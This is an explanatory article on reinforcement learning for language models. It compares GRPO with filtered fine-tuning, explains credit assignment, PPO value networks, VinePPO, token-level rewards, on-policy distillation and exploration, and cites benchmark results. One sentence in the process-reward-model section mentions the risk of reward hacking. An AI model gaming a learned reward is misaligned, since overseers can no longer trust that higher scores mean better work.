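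To get from GRPO to this procedure, they first drop the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect. They also set aside clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift a token's probability. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so it can move outside the sum over tokens. With a reward of 0 or 1, all correct responses to a prompt have the same positive advantage, *A*⁺, and all wrong ones have the same negative advantage, *A*⁻. Leaving out the corrections for response length and for slightly outdated samples, the update for one prompt is proportional to

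$$A^{+}\sum_{\text{correct }y}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;A^{-}\sum_{\text{wrong }y}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The first sum is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses. The second is the same gradient for the wrong responses, with the sign reversed. Only the weights still differ. With three correct responses out of eight, GRPO's weights are +0.625 and −0.375, as before, rescaled by a common factor, while Samineni and colleagues always use +0.5 and −0.5. The ratio between the two weights is the same in both schemes only if half the responses are correct.

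The algebra is correct, but it doesn't use the first assumption. The game in which the coins land one at a time has real transitions and isn't a bandit. Yet with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the basic policy gradient raises the probability of every pick in the successful runs, and failed runs contribute nothing, so here too the policy learns to imitate its own successes. The resemblance to filtered fine-tuning therefore comes from using the basic policy gradient with a return of 0 or 1, and it can't show that language-model training is RL in name only.

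"Supervised" also has a broader meaning than usual here. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of example responses and never trains the model to make a response less likely. The filtered version samples responses from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy, which is the same loop as in RL. Samineni and colleagues themselves say the value of RL in this setting comes from exploring with the current model and filtering by outcome. In an earlier abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, they more bluntly describe an MDP that "doesn't quite need the RL/GRPO apparatus", but they also say they believe in RL as a tool for training language models and call for a better formulation.

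With the name set aside, a practical question remains, which is whether GRPO's extra machinery improves the results.

### GRPO against filtered fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and on Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic. They also took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Every method sampled five responses per question. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in some of their experiments.

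| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Filtered, correct and wrong responses | Filtered, correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.3 | 92.1 | 91.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 0.0 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
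| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

On GSM8K, GRPO and the filtered method with both kinds of response score nearly the same. The GSM8K and Countdown test sets have about 1,000 problems each, so a score has a sampling error of up to about 1.6 percentage points, and the gaps on GSM8K are too small to mean much. The Qwen3-8B result suggests that the similarity extends beyond very small models.

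The other rows fit the claim of equivalence less well. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, GRPO led by 5.5 points, and training on correct responses alone finished 18 points behind it. On MATH-500, training with GRPO made the Llama model worse, while the filtered method improved it. The filtered method finished 15 points ahead there, though Samineni and colleagues call its performance "slightly higher". These exceptions don't consistently favour GRPO, but they show that the two methods can produce different models.

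When trained only on wrong responses, the two Qwen2.5 models scored 55.3% and 76.0% on GSM8K, about the same as with the other methods, but both scored 0 on Countdown. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) lists the success of such training among several reported results that are counterintuitive and have few parallels in traditional RL. The scores may differ between the two tasks because lowering the probability of wrong responses shifts that probability to everything else the model might write. This helps if the model already puts much of the remaining probability on correct answers, which neither Qwen model seems to have done on Countdown.

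Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, stripped the procedure down further. They treat the training as a contextual bandit that receives its contexts in batches. Their baseline samples one response to each of 32 prompts and uses the raw reward of 0 or 1 as the weight. Wrong responses have a weight of 0, so apart from the KL penalty this amounts to fine-tuning on the correct ones. (*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) goes one step further and uses a single training question, which removes even the context.)

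Xie and colleagues trained three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose by 44 to 60 percentage points. On MATH, a harder set, it rose by 18 points for one model, 5 for another and not at all for the third. Using GRPO's advantage, computed from eight responses per prompt, added between 0 and 10 points. These results are consistent with Samineni and colleagues' view that most of the improvement comes from sampling responses and checking them. They also show that the choice of model and dataset can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

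Some of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. The three models in this study had already been trained to follow instructions, yet they started at 0% to 2%. In *RL in Name Only?*, a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics rose from 0.07% to between 82% and 84% with GRPO, PPO and the filtered method. Such a model can surely do primary-school arithmetic, so the verifier probably could not find its answers until training taught it the expected format. Any method that teaches the format would then produce a similar jump, even if the methods differ in other ways.

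Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question such comparisons more broadly in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They found that training on a benchmark's training set gives nearly the same score as training directly on its test set, and they conclude that current benchmarks are inadequate for judging progress in RL for language models. Two methods can therefore score alike on such a benchmark even if models learn different things from them.

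### Longer wrong answers

Samineni and colleagues also offer an explanation for the growing length of responses during RL, which DeepSeek's developers had linked to better reasoning. The original form of GRPO divides a response's advantage by its number of tokens. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.375, each token gets −0.00375 in a 100-token response but only −0.000375 in a 1,000-token one. Longer wrong responses therefore receive a smaller penalty per token. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones.

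When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on Countdown with GRPO, the average length of its wrong responses first fell and then rose substantially, while correct responses grew only slightly. The problems a model still gets wrong late in training are also the hardest, so wrong responses may have grown longer because harder problems lead to longer attempts. But training on correct responses alone also left the hardest problems unsolved, and wrong responses did not show the same growth. That comparison supports the explanation for this model and task, but it doesn't rule out that longer reasoning helps on harder problems.

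However, the bias has a narrower cause than the paper's title suggests: one term in GRPO's formula, which divides the reward by the response's length. Spreading a reward evenly over the tokens doesn't require this division. In the basic policy gradient, every token of a wrong response gets the full −0.375, and Dr. GRPO, a later variant, removes the division while still giving one reward per response. A programmer can delete the term without changing what counts as a state.

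### Showing the model the board

The first assumption may also matter for another reason: a list of past actions can determine the current state and still be a poor way to present it. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, illustrate this with a combination lock that has ten positions in a row. At each position, one of two buttons advances to the next position and the other returns to the start. They trained a small neural network that received the current position, and it learned the combination within 30,000 steps. A second small network, which received the list of earlier presses instead, had not reached the end after 800,000 steps.

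The list determines the position, so both networks had the information they needed. But the first network had only ten different inputs, while the second had to learn that many different lists lead to the same position. Yuan and Xie also derive bounds on the error after training. When a policy reads histories, the experience it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A compact state can avoid that growth, but it adds some error if the program has to estimate the state.

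They then trained language models with GRPO on three kinds of puzzle: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid under inequality signs). The reward was 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The percentages below are for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on puzzles as hard as those in training.

| What the model sees before each move | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
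|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

Moves in these puzzles have fixed effects, so no new information arrives from outside and a plan fixed in advance could solve each one. By the coin test, they are one-step choices. But the same algorithm with the same reward failed almost completely on two of them when the model had to work from past moves, and succeeded on most once it saw the board. Most of the gain came from showing the model the board, and the rest from leaving out the past moves.

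Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude about ordinary reasoning models. During testing, a second language model, trained to predict the next board, supplied the boards. The policy also had to output each move without writing any reasoning first, a rule Yuan and Xie imposed because models that could reason began to predict future boards in their own text. A reasoning model can thus write down the state itself, as it does when it writes 740 and 148 before reaching 888. The experiments don't measure how much an external board would help such a model.

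## When does the reward arrive, and which tokens get the credit?

CartPole gives a point for every step, but some classical RL tasks give a reward only at the end. A program that learns Go plays a game of perhaps 200 moves and then receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The result doesn't show which moves won or lost the game, and working that out is called the credit assignment problem. The same problem arises when a language model writes 1,000 tokens of mathematics and a verifier marks only the final answer.

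Go programs deal with the delay partly by predicting who will win. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, used a value network to estimate the outcome of a game from the board position. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after a move, the move was probably good, so moves can be evaluated before the game ends. Some, but not all, training methods for language models use the same idea.

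### Why the discount is usually 1

A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 is common in classical RL. At that value, a token generated 1,000 tokens before the reward gets 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of the credit for it. The opening of a maths response often determines the method, while the last few tokens may only copy the result into a box, yet those last tokens would get over 20,000 times as much credit as the first ones. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the fraction to 0.90 for a token 1,000 tokens before the reward, but it is still only 0.05 for a token 30,000 tokens before it.

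A response always ends, at the latest when it hits the length limit, so its return stays finite without discounting. For this reason, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the discount factor γ to 1 in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*.

### From a late reward to an advantage for each token

PPO's value model, also called a value network, reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the expected return from that point, written *V*(*s*). With a 0-or-1 reward and no discounting, *V*(*s*) is the chance that the current policy will go on to give a correct answer. PPO then measures how far each step changes the outlook:

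$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

This is the reward received at step *t* plus the change in the prediction. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the present and later changes, with a second factor, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. It restates the problem, finds the key idea and finishes the calculation correctly. For simplicity, the table treats each step as one action, with γ = 1 and accurate predictions.

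| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Find the key idea | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Finish the calculation | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With λ = 0, credit goes exactly to the steps where the chance of success changed, but only because the predictions were accurate. With λ = 1, each step's credit is the sum of the changes from that step onward, which equals the actual reward minus the prediction at that step. The restatement then gets credit for what came later, but errors in the value network no longer distort the update on average.

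λ multiplies γ, so it also acts like a second discount. At λ = 0.95, a change in expected reward at the final token is multiplied by only about 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier. This does little harm if the predictions have already risen along the way, but if they haven't, hardly any of the reward reaches the early tokens. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for λ. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers consistently got better results from PPO with λ = 1 than with 0.95.

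### Comparing responses to the same prompt

GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) save memory by not using a value network. Instead, they sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each response's reward with the others'.

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. RLOO instead subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward. That average is 1/3 for a correct response and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3.

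RLOO leaves a response out of its own baseline because including it makes the update too small on average, by a factor of 3/4 in a group of four. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect, since it changes how much each prompt counts. If only one of the four responses is correct, GRPO gives it about +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, while RLOO gives +1 and −1/3. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. (If all four fail, both methods give 0.)

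GRPO and RLOO both give every token in a response the same advantage. The group's average reward estimates the value at the prompt, which is the chance of success before any of the response is written, and neither method updates that estimate as the response develops. In the three-step example, with a baseline of 0.5 and no rescaling, every token in the restatement of the problem, the key idea and the final calculation gets an advantage of +0.5.

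### The case for one score per response

He and colleagues argue that this is less crude than it looks. Suppose each token has its own true reward, *r*₁ to *r*_T, which nobody can measure, and these rewards add up to the score for the whole response, *R*. Ideally, training would weight each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onward, because a token can't affect earlier rewards.

Those earlier rewards are already fixed when the model picks token *t*. They act like a baseline, so adding them to the token's weight doesn't change the gradient on average. The weight then becomes the sum of all the rewards, which is *R*:

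$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+\cdots+r_T)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here *y* with the subscript "<*t*" means the tokens before token *t*. The right-hand side uses only the response's score, yet it gives the same average update as the unknown token rewards would. He and colleagues prove that this also holds with a discount factor, and conclude that developers can focus on improving the reward for whole responses.

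The right-hand side is also the basic policy gradient, which weights every action by the return of the whole episode. Classical RL uses the same step in reverse, dropping the rewards that came before each action to reduce noise. So the theorem isn't specific to language. It holds only if the score is the sum of the token rewards, and if a reward model scores a response incorrectly, the theorem doesn't correct the error.

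The theorem is also only about averages. Suppose a response consists of 100 choices, each between two equally likely options, and only one choice determines whether the answer is right. After subtracting the average reward, every choice in a correct response gets +0.5 and every choice in a wrong one gets −0.5. The update always pushes the decisive choice in the right direction, but it pushes the other 99 in random directions. These random pushes cancel out over many responses but not within a small batch. With 4 responses, the random part of the update is about five times as large as the useful part, and it takes 99 responses to make them equal. A single response would be enough if the program could identify the decisive choice and give credit only to that one.

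He and colleagues concede that a single response gives an estimate with "an apparent margin of error". They expect a baseline that changes during the response, as in PPO, to give smoother updates than GRPO's fixed one. They predict that PPO may do better than GRPO if PPO's value network is well trained. Their algorithm, TRePO, replaces the value network with extra samples from points within the response.

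### Restarting from a partial response

Such sampling is easy with text because a program can repeatedly feed a partial response back into the model and let it continue, whereas Gymnasium's standard interface only allows a restart from the beginning of an episode. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's value network. It divides a response into reasoning steps and samples several continuations from the end of each one. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates *V*(*s*) at that point. If 3 of 10 succeed before a step and 8 of 10 after it, all tokens in that step get an advantage of +0.5. The policy isn't trained on the continuations.

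These measurements showed that most steps hardly change the chance of solving a problem. They also showed that PPO's value networks ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. This may explain why dropping the networks, as GRPO does, hurts performance so little.

VinePPO outperformed PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The extra sampling generally made each training iteration slower, but VinePPO needed fewer iterations and passed the other methods' best results in up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time. At the same training accuracy, it also scored higher on test problems than the other methods. The comparison with PPO is fairly well controlled, because Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively and then changed only how it estimates advantages. The experiments don't show whether restarts are worthwhile for responses of tens of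 thousands of tokens, where each continuation takes far more compute.

In one test of value networks, Chen and colleagues estimated the chance of success for about 5,000 partial responses to 1,000 maths problems, using 20 continuations of each. Using the group average for every position, as GRPO does, was off by 0.164 on average. A PPO value network that had not yet seen the test data was off by 0.161, and its predictions stayed close to the group average. So although the network produces a separate value for every token, its values gave almost no information about individual steps.

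Hista is a method designed to give better estimates without needing continuations. It compares a partial response with parts of the other sampled responses, using the numbers the language model uses to represent text. If the most similar parts come from responses that ended well, it predicts a high chance of success. The table shows the average error on five kinds of problem.

| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | Maths | Science | General | Programming |
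|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average (GRPO) | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO value network, on data it trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Three continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Part of each error comes from the figure the estimates are compared with. If the true chance is 50%, a figure based on 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect estimate would not have zero error.

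Training with these better estimates produced modest gains. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a successor to GRPO, and trained nine base models. The average score on eight maths benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points for eight of the models and fell by 0.4 points for the ninth.

Process reward models score each step of a response, usually after training on labels for individual steps. They can catch a wrong step in a response whose final answer happens to be right, but Chen and colleagues note that they mainly measure whether the reasoning is correct and don't estimate the chance of success. The two can differ a lot, because a correct step such as restating the problem may not help, and a model may later correct a mistake. Step labels are also expensive if people provide them, so several groups now generate them from continuations, much as VinePPO does. A learned step score also brings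 back the risk of reward hacking, which led DeepSeek's developers to avoid neural reward models for intermediate steps.

### Splitting a reward model's score

In RLHF, the reward model processes every token before it produces a score, so its internal calculations may show which tokens mattered. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's final layer. A token with 3% of the attention gets 3% of the score as its own reward. Without discounting, any way of dividing the score leaves the total reward unchanged, so the best policy is also unchanged.

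They compared this with ordinary RLHF and with spreading the score evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split achieved most of the improvement, even though it contains no information about which tokens mattered. It also kept training stable when Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, a length at which ordinary RLHF often failed. The likely reason is that it removes the delay. With λ below 1, a reward at the end hardly reaches the early tokens until the value network has learned to predict it, whereas a reward spread across the tokens reaches them immediately.

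Higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers, so a language model also compared the dialogue responses. It picked the response from attention-based training over the one from ordinary RLHF 69% of the time. One limitation is that attention weights are never negative, so if a response gets a positive score, even its worst sentence gets a positive reward.

A token with a high attention weight may have little influence on the score. Koo and colleagues therefore estimated influence with SHAP and LIME, two methods that hide parts of the text and measure how the score changes. They also searched automatically for the best mixture of these signals. On one dialogue dataset, ordinary RLHF had a 48.7% win rate against the model before RL, and using a tuned version of LIME raised it to 57.6%. On a second dataset, the same method scored 56.7%, slightly below the 57.6% of ordinary RLHF, and a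 mixture of SHAP and LIME did best with 64.8%. Finer credit improved the win rate on both datasets, but the best method differed between them.

### Token rewards from DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes preferred responses more likely, relative to the reference policy, and rejected ones less likely. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use the resulting model to score each token for a second round of training with PPO:

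$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the DPO model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, the token's reward is β × 0.69. If the DPO model gives it only 0.1, the reward is β × −1.10. Unlike an attention weight, this signal can reward one part of a response and penalise another. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which uses this signal, also adds a score for the whole response at the end, partly to prevent extremely long or short answers.

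With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RTO scored 27.0 and PPO scored 19.5 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses and the score is corrected for length. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, RTO scored 20.3 and PPO scored 16.2 after a correction for style. RTO also matched PPO's performance with one eighth of the data.

The comparison changes more than the timing, though. RTO gets its token rewards from the DPO model, which PPO doesn't use, and its response-level reward model has 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. He and colleagues ask whether such methods gain from finer credit or from additional information. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses neither RL nor token rewards, scored 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so token rewards aren't necessary for most of the gain on that benchmark. But it scored only 14.5 on Arena-Hard.

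Zhong and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that token rewards reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are 100,000 possible 5-token responses. A learner that sees only total scores and treats the responses as unrelated has to try them all to be sure of finding the best one. With token rewards, it can rule out every response that shares a bad opening. If the ideal model gives its best response a probability of at least 1%, their method needs at most about 1,000 tries.

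This doesn't contradict the theorem on response-level rewards, which concerns the average direction of an update, not the number of samples needed. But it overstates the advantage in practice, because each update also affects similar responses.

### At most one bit

A pass-or-fail reward can only contain so much information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a response passes with probability *p*, its reward carries on average

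$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at *p* = 0.5. If 10% of responses pass, the average is 0.47 bits, and if 1% pass, it is 0.08. In that last case, a pass is worth 6.6 bits but is rare, while a failure tells the trainer almost nothing new.

A right-or-wrong reward carries no more information for a 10,000-token proof than for a one-word answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training on such rewards to learning chess from the results of one's games without a coach.

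Sampling eight responses can yield up to 8 bits, and checking VinePPO's continuations yields more. Partial credit also helps, since a count of how many of 10 tests passed has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. Dividing one verifier mark evenly among the tokens adds no information. The limit doesn't measure how useful each bit is. For example, a single bit that favours checking one's work may improve the answers to thousands of other problems.

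### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gets around the limit by having a second language model, the teacher, judge each token. "On-policy" means that the model in training, the student, writes the responses itself. The teacher reads each response and calculates the probability it would have given to every token. The advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

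If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. The negative of this advantage, averaged over the student's own tokens, is the student's KL divergence from the teacher. Code that already has a KL penalty therefore needs little change beyond replacing the reference policy with the teacher.

Thinking Machines set the discount factor to 0, the opposite of the usual choice, so the update for each token uses only that token's own score. Including the scores of later tokens would be more correct mathematically, but it didn't improve results.

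Their post uses the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is 0, because the cubes melt, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable given everything before it. GRPO would give all these tokens the same negative advantage.

On-policy distillation can also take much less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cite figures from Qwen3's developers, who started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These figures exclude the compute used to produce the teacher. Distillation also requires a teacher that is already better than the model being trained, whereas RL needs only a way to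 check answers.

Denser feedback can also be inaccurate, because the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports substantial noise in the teacher's scores. It attributes most of the student's improvement to making unlikely tokens even less likely, and a much smaller share to the teacher's guidance. If that is right, the student gains less from the teacher's knowledge than one would expect from such dense feedback.

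On-policy distillation nevertheless became a regular part of training in 2026, mainly to combine several skills in one model. Developers first train a separate specialist for each area, such as maths or coding, often with RL. The final model then answers prompts from all areas, and the specialist in each prompt's area scores the tokens of the answer. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it.

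The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) writes the method as an RL objective with a separate advantage for every token. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one student, whose only objective at this stage was to match its teachers, with no reward for correct answers. Such recipes use both kinds of credit, since a specialist can learn its skill from one reward per response and the final model then learns that skill token by token.

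*MOPD* (2026) reports that, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its method closed 91% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher in every area. It scored 5.5 points higher on a normalised scale than the next-best alternative. The alternatives included RL on all areas at once, RL on one area after another, and averaging the specialists' weights. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text rather than the student's own responses did as well as MOPD, and merging the specialists' weights achieved most of the gains.

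## Why is exploration hard in classical RL, and what does a pretrained model change?

Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known. It matters because a policy learns only from rewards it has received, so a policy that keeps repeating the best action it has found so far may never find a better one.

Yuan and Xie's combination lock, with two buttons and ten positions, is a mild case. Random presses get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Now give the lock four buttons and 20 positions, end the attempt at the first wrong press, and pay a reward of 1 only when it opens. Random play succeeds with probability

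$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{20}\approx 9\times10^{-13},$$

or about once in 10^12 attempts. At a million attempts per second, the first success takes 13 days on average. With five more positions it takes 36 years. Until then every return is 0, and the policy after a trillion failures is the same as before the first one.

The lock is hard only for a program that explores at random. A program that sees its position and remembers which presses moved it forward can repeat those presses and then test one new button per attempt. It needs at most four attempts per position, or 80 in all.

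### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known real case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. The player scores the first points by picking up a key. To reach it, the player must climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull, and most mistakes are fatal. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image in 2015, scored 0 on this one.

One remedy was an exploration bonus, an extra reward for states the program has rarely seen. In its simplest form, the program trains on

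$$r+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where *N*(*s*) counts the visits to state *s* and *c* sets the size of the bonus. On the lock, a position the program has reached 100 times pays 0.1*c*, and the next position pays the full *c* on the first visit. The program therefore gets a reward for progress without anyone telling it the combination. Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so later methods replaced the count with an estimate of how unfamiliar an image is.

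Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this means it doesn't have to survive the first rooms by luck each time. It averaged more than 43,000 points on the game.

Language models can use restarts too, as VinePPO does, but a bonus for new states is harder to apply. Almost every 500-token response is new, so a bonus based on simple counts would reward nonsense as much as a new idea.

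### Better odds at every step

Pretraining helps in a different way, by making the right action more likely at each step. If a policy presses the right button at each position of the 20-position lock with probability 0.86 instead of 0.25, it opens the lock in about 5% of its attempts (0.86^20).

A starting model that solves a problem 5% of the time needs 20 samples on average to find a correct response. The chance of at least one success in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that a single sample succeeds. With *p* = 0.05, 20 samples give a 64% chance, and reaching 95% takes 59 samples. That is still far fewer than 10^12 attempts, and the number needed falls as training raises *p*.

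Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe this as one of two main differences from RL on Atari or Go. The other is that a language model has exponentially more possible outputs, so RL from random weights would almost never earn a reward. They argue that pretraining makes exploration much easier but also limits it. Responses unlike those the model usually produces are mostly invalid or nonsensical and earn nothing, so training pushes the policy back towards its usual responses.

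The advantage also shrinks with length. If the lock had 200 positions, a policy that was right 86% of the time at each position would open it about once in 10^13 attempts, which is worse than random play on the original lock.

### What the starting model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower limit on the cost of learning that depends on the starting model. They treat a response as a single choice and include a KL penalty with weight β. Let π* be the best policy under that penalty and π_ref the starting model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

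$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the best policy gives a certain proof a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.001, the ratio for that proof is 500. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses you have to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

We can measure how much work learning takes by how many responses the model must generate and how many must be scored. A method such as online DPO, which samples from the current policy and updates on those samples, can need about C_cov scores. XPO, a variant with an exploration bonus, needs a number of scores that doesn't depend on coverage. However, its training objective is awkward to optimise, and nobody has shown that this can be done in a reasonable time.

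Foster and colleagues show that without good coverage, an algorithm can learn from a small number of scores, but not with a reasonable amount of computation. In their proof, one high-reward response is hidden among many. An algorithm can find it by drawing about C_cov responses from the starting model, by searching for model weights that make it likely, or by scoring a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. In the weight search, the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable features.

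They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs a lot of computation only when coverage is poor. It generates many responses but obtains scores mainly when two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not. This saves little when a verifier compares two numbers, but a lot when each score requires a person or a slow proof checker.

The KL penalty limits how large the coefficient can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can multiply a response's original probability by at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This limit makes the learning problem easier by making its goal more modest. At that β, even the best policy would give a correct response that started at a probability of 10^−12 a probability below 10^−7.

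Foster and colleagues proved these results for linear softmax policies, which correspond roughly to a language model in which only the last layer can change. The lower bound also uses a single prompt. In practice, a model trains on thousands of prompts, and success on easier ones may gradually raise its chances on harder ones. The theorem doesn't cover that effect, so it can't rule it out.

They also show that the work required can depend on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses, if the algorithm may restart from partial responses and the best policy has a suitable form. For the 200-position lock, the ratio is about 10^13 for the whole combination but only 1/0.86, or about 1.16, at each position. Go-Explore benefited from restarts for much the same reason.

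### Groups in which every response fails

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2026 survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun say the main difficulty in RLVR is exploring a large response space when rewards are sparse, which they compare to estimating the probability of rare events. They disagree with the common view that exploration is no longer the main difficulty once training starts from a pretrained model.

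The arithmetic of GRPO supports them on hard problems, where many groups contain no correct response and so give no gradient.

| Success rate on the problem | Average samples until the first success | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 20 | 44% |
| 1% | 100 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 98% |

If a model generates 16 responses to each of 128 problems and has a success rate of 0.1%, only about two problems would get a correct response. The model would learn from the responses to those two problems, which are about 32 of the 2,048 it generated.

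A model's average score can hide such problems. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. A single response was correct 9.9% of the time. When the model generated 256 responses per problem, at least one was correct for 67.2% of the problems. If every problem had been equally hard, that figure would have been close to 100%. For the unsolved third, the success rate was probably below 1%, so groups of eight responses, the size Yue and colleagues used in training, would rarely include a correct one.

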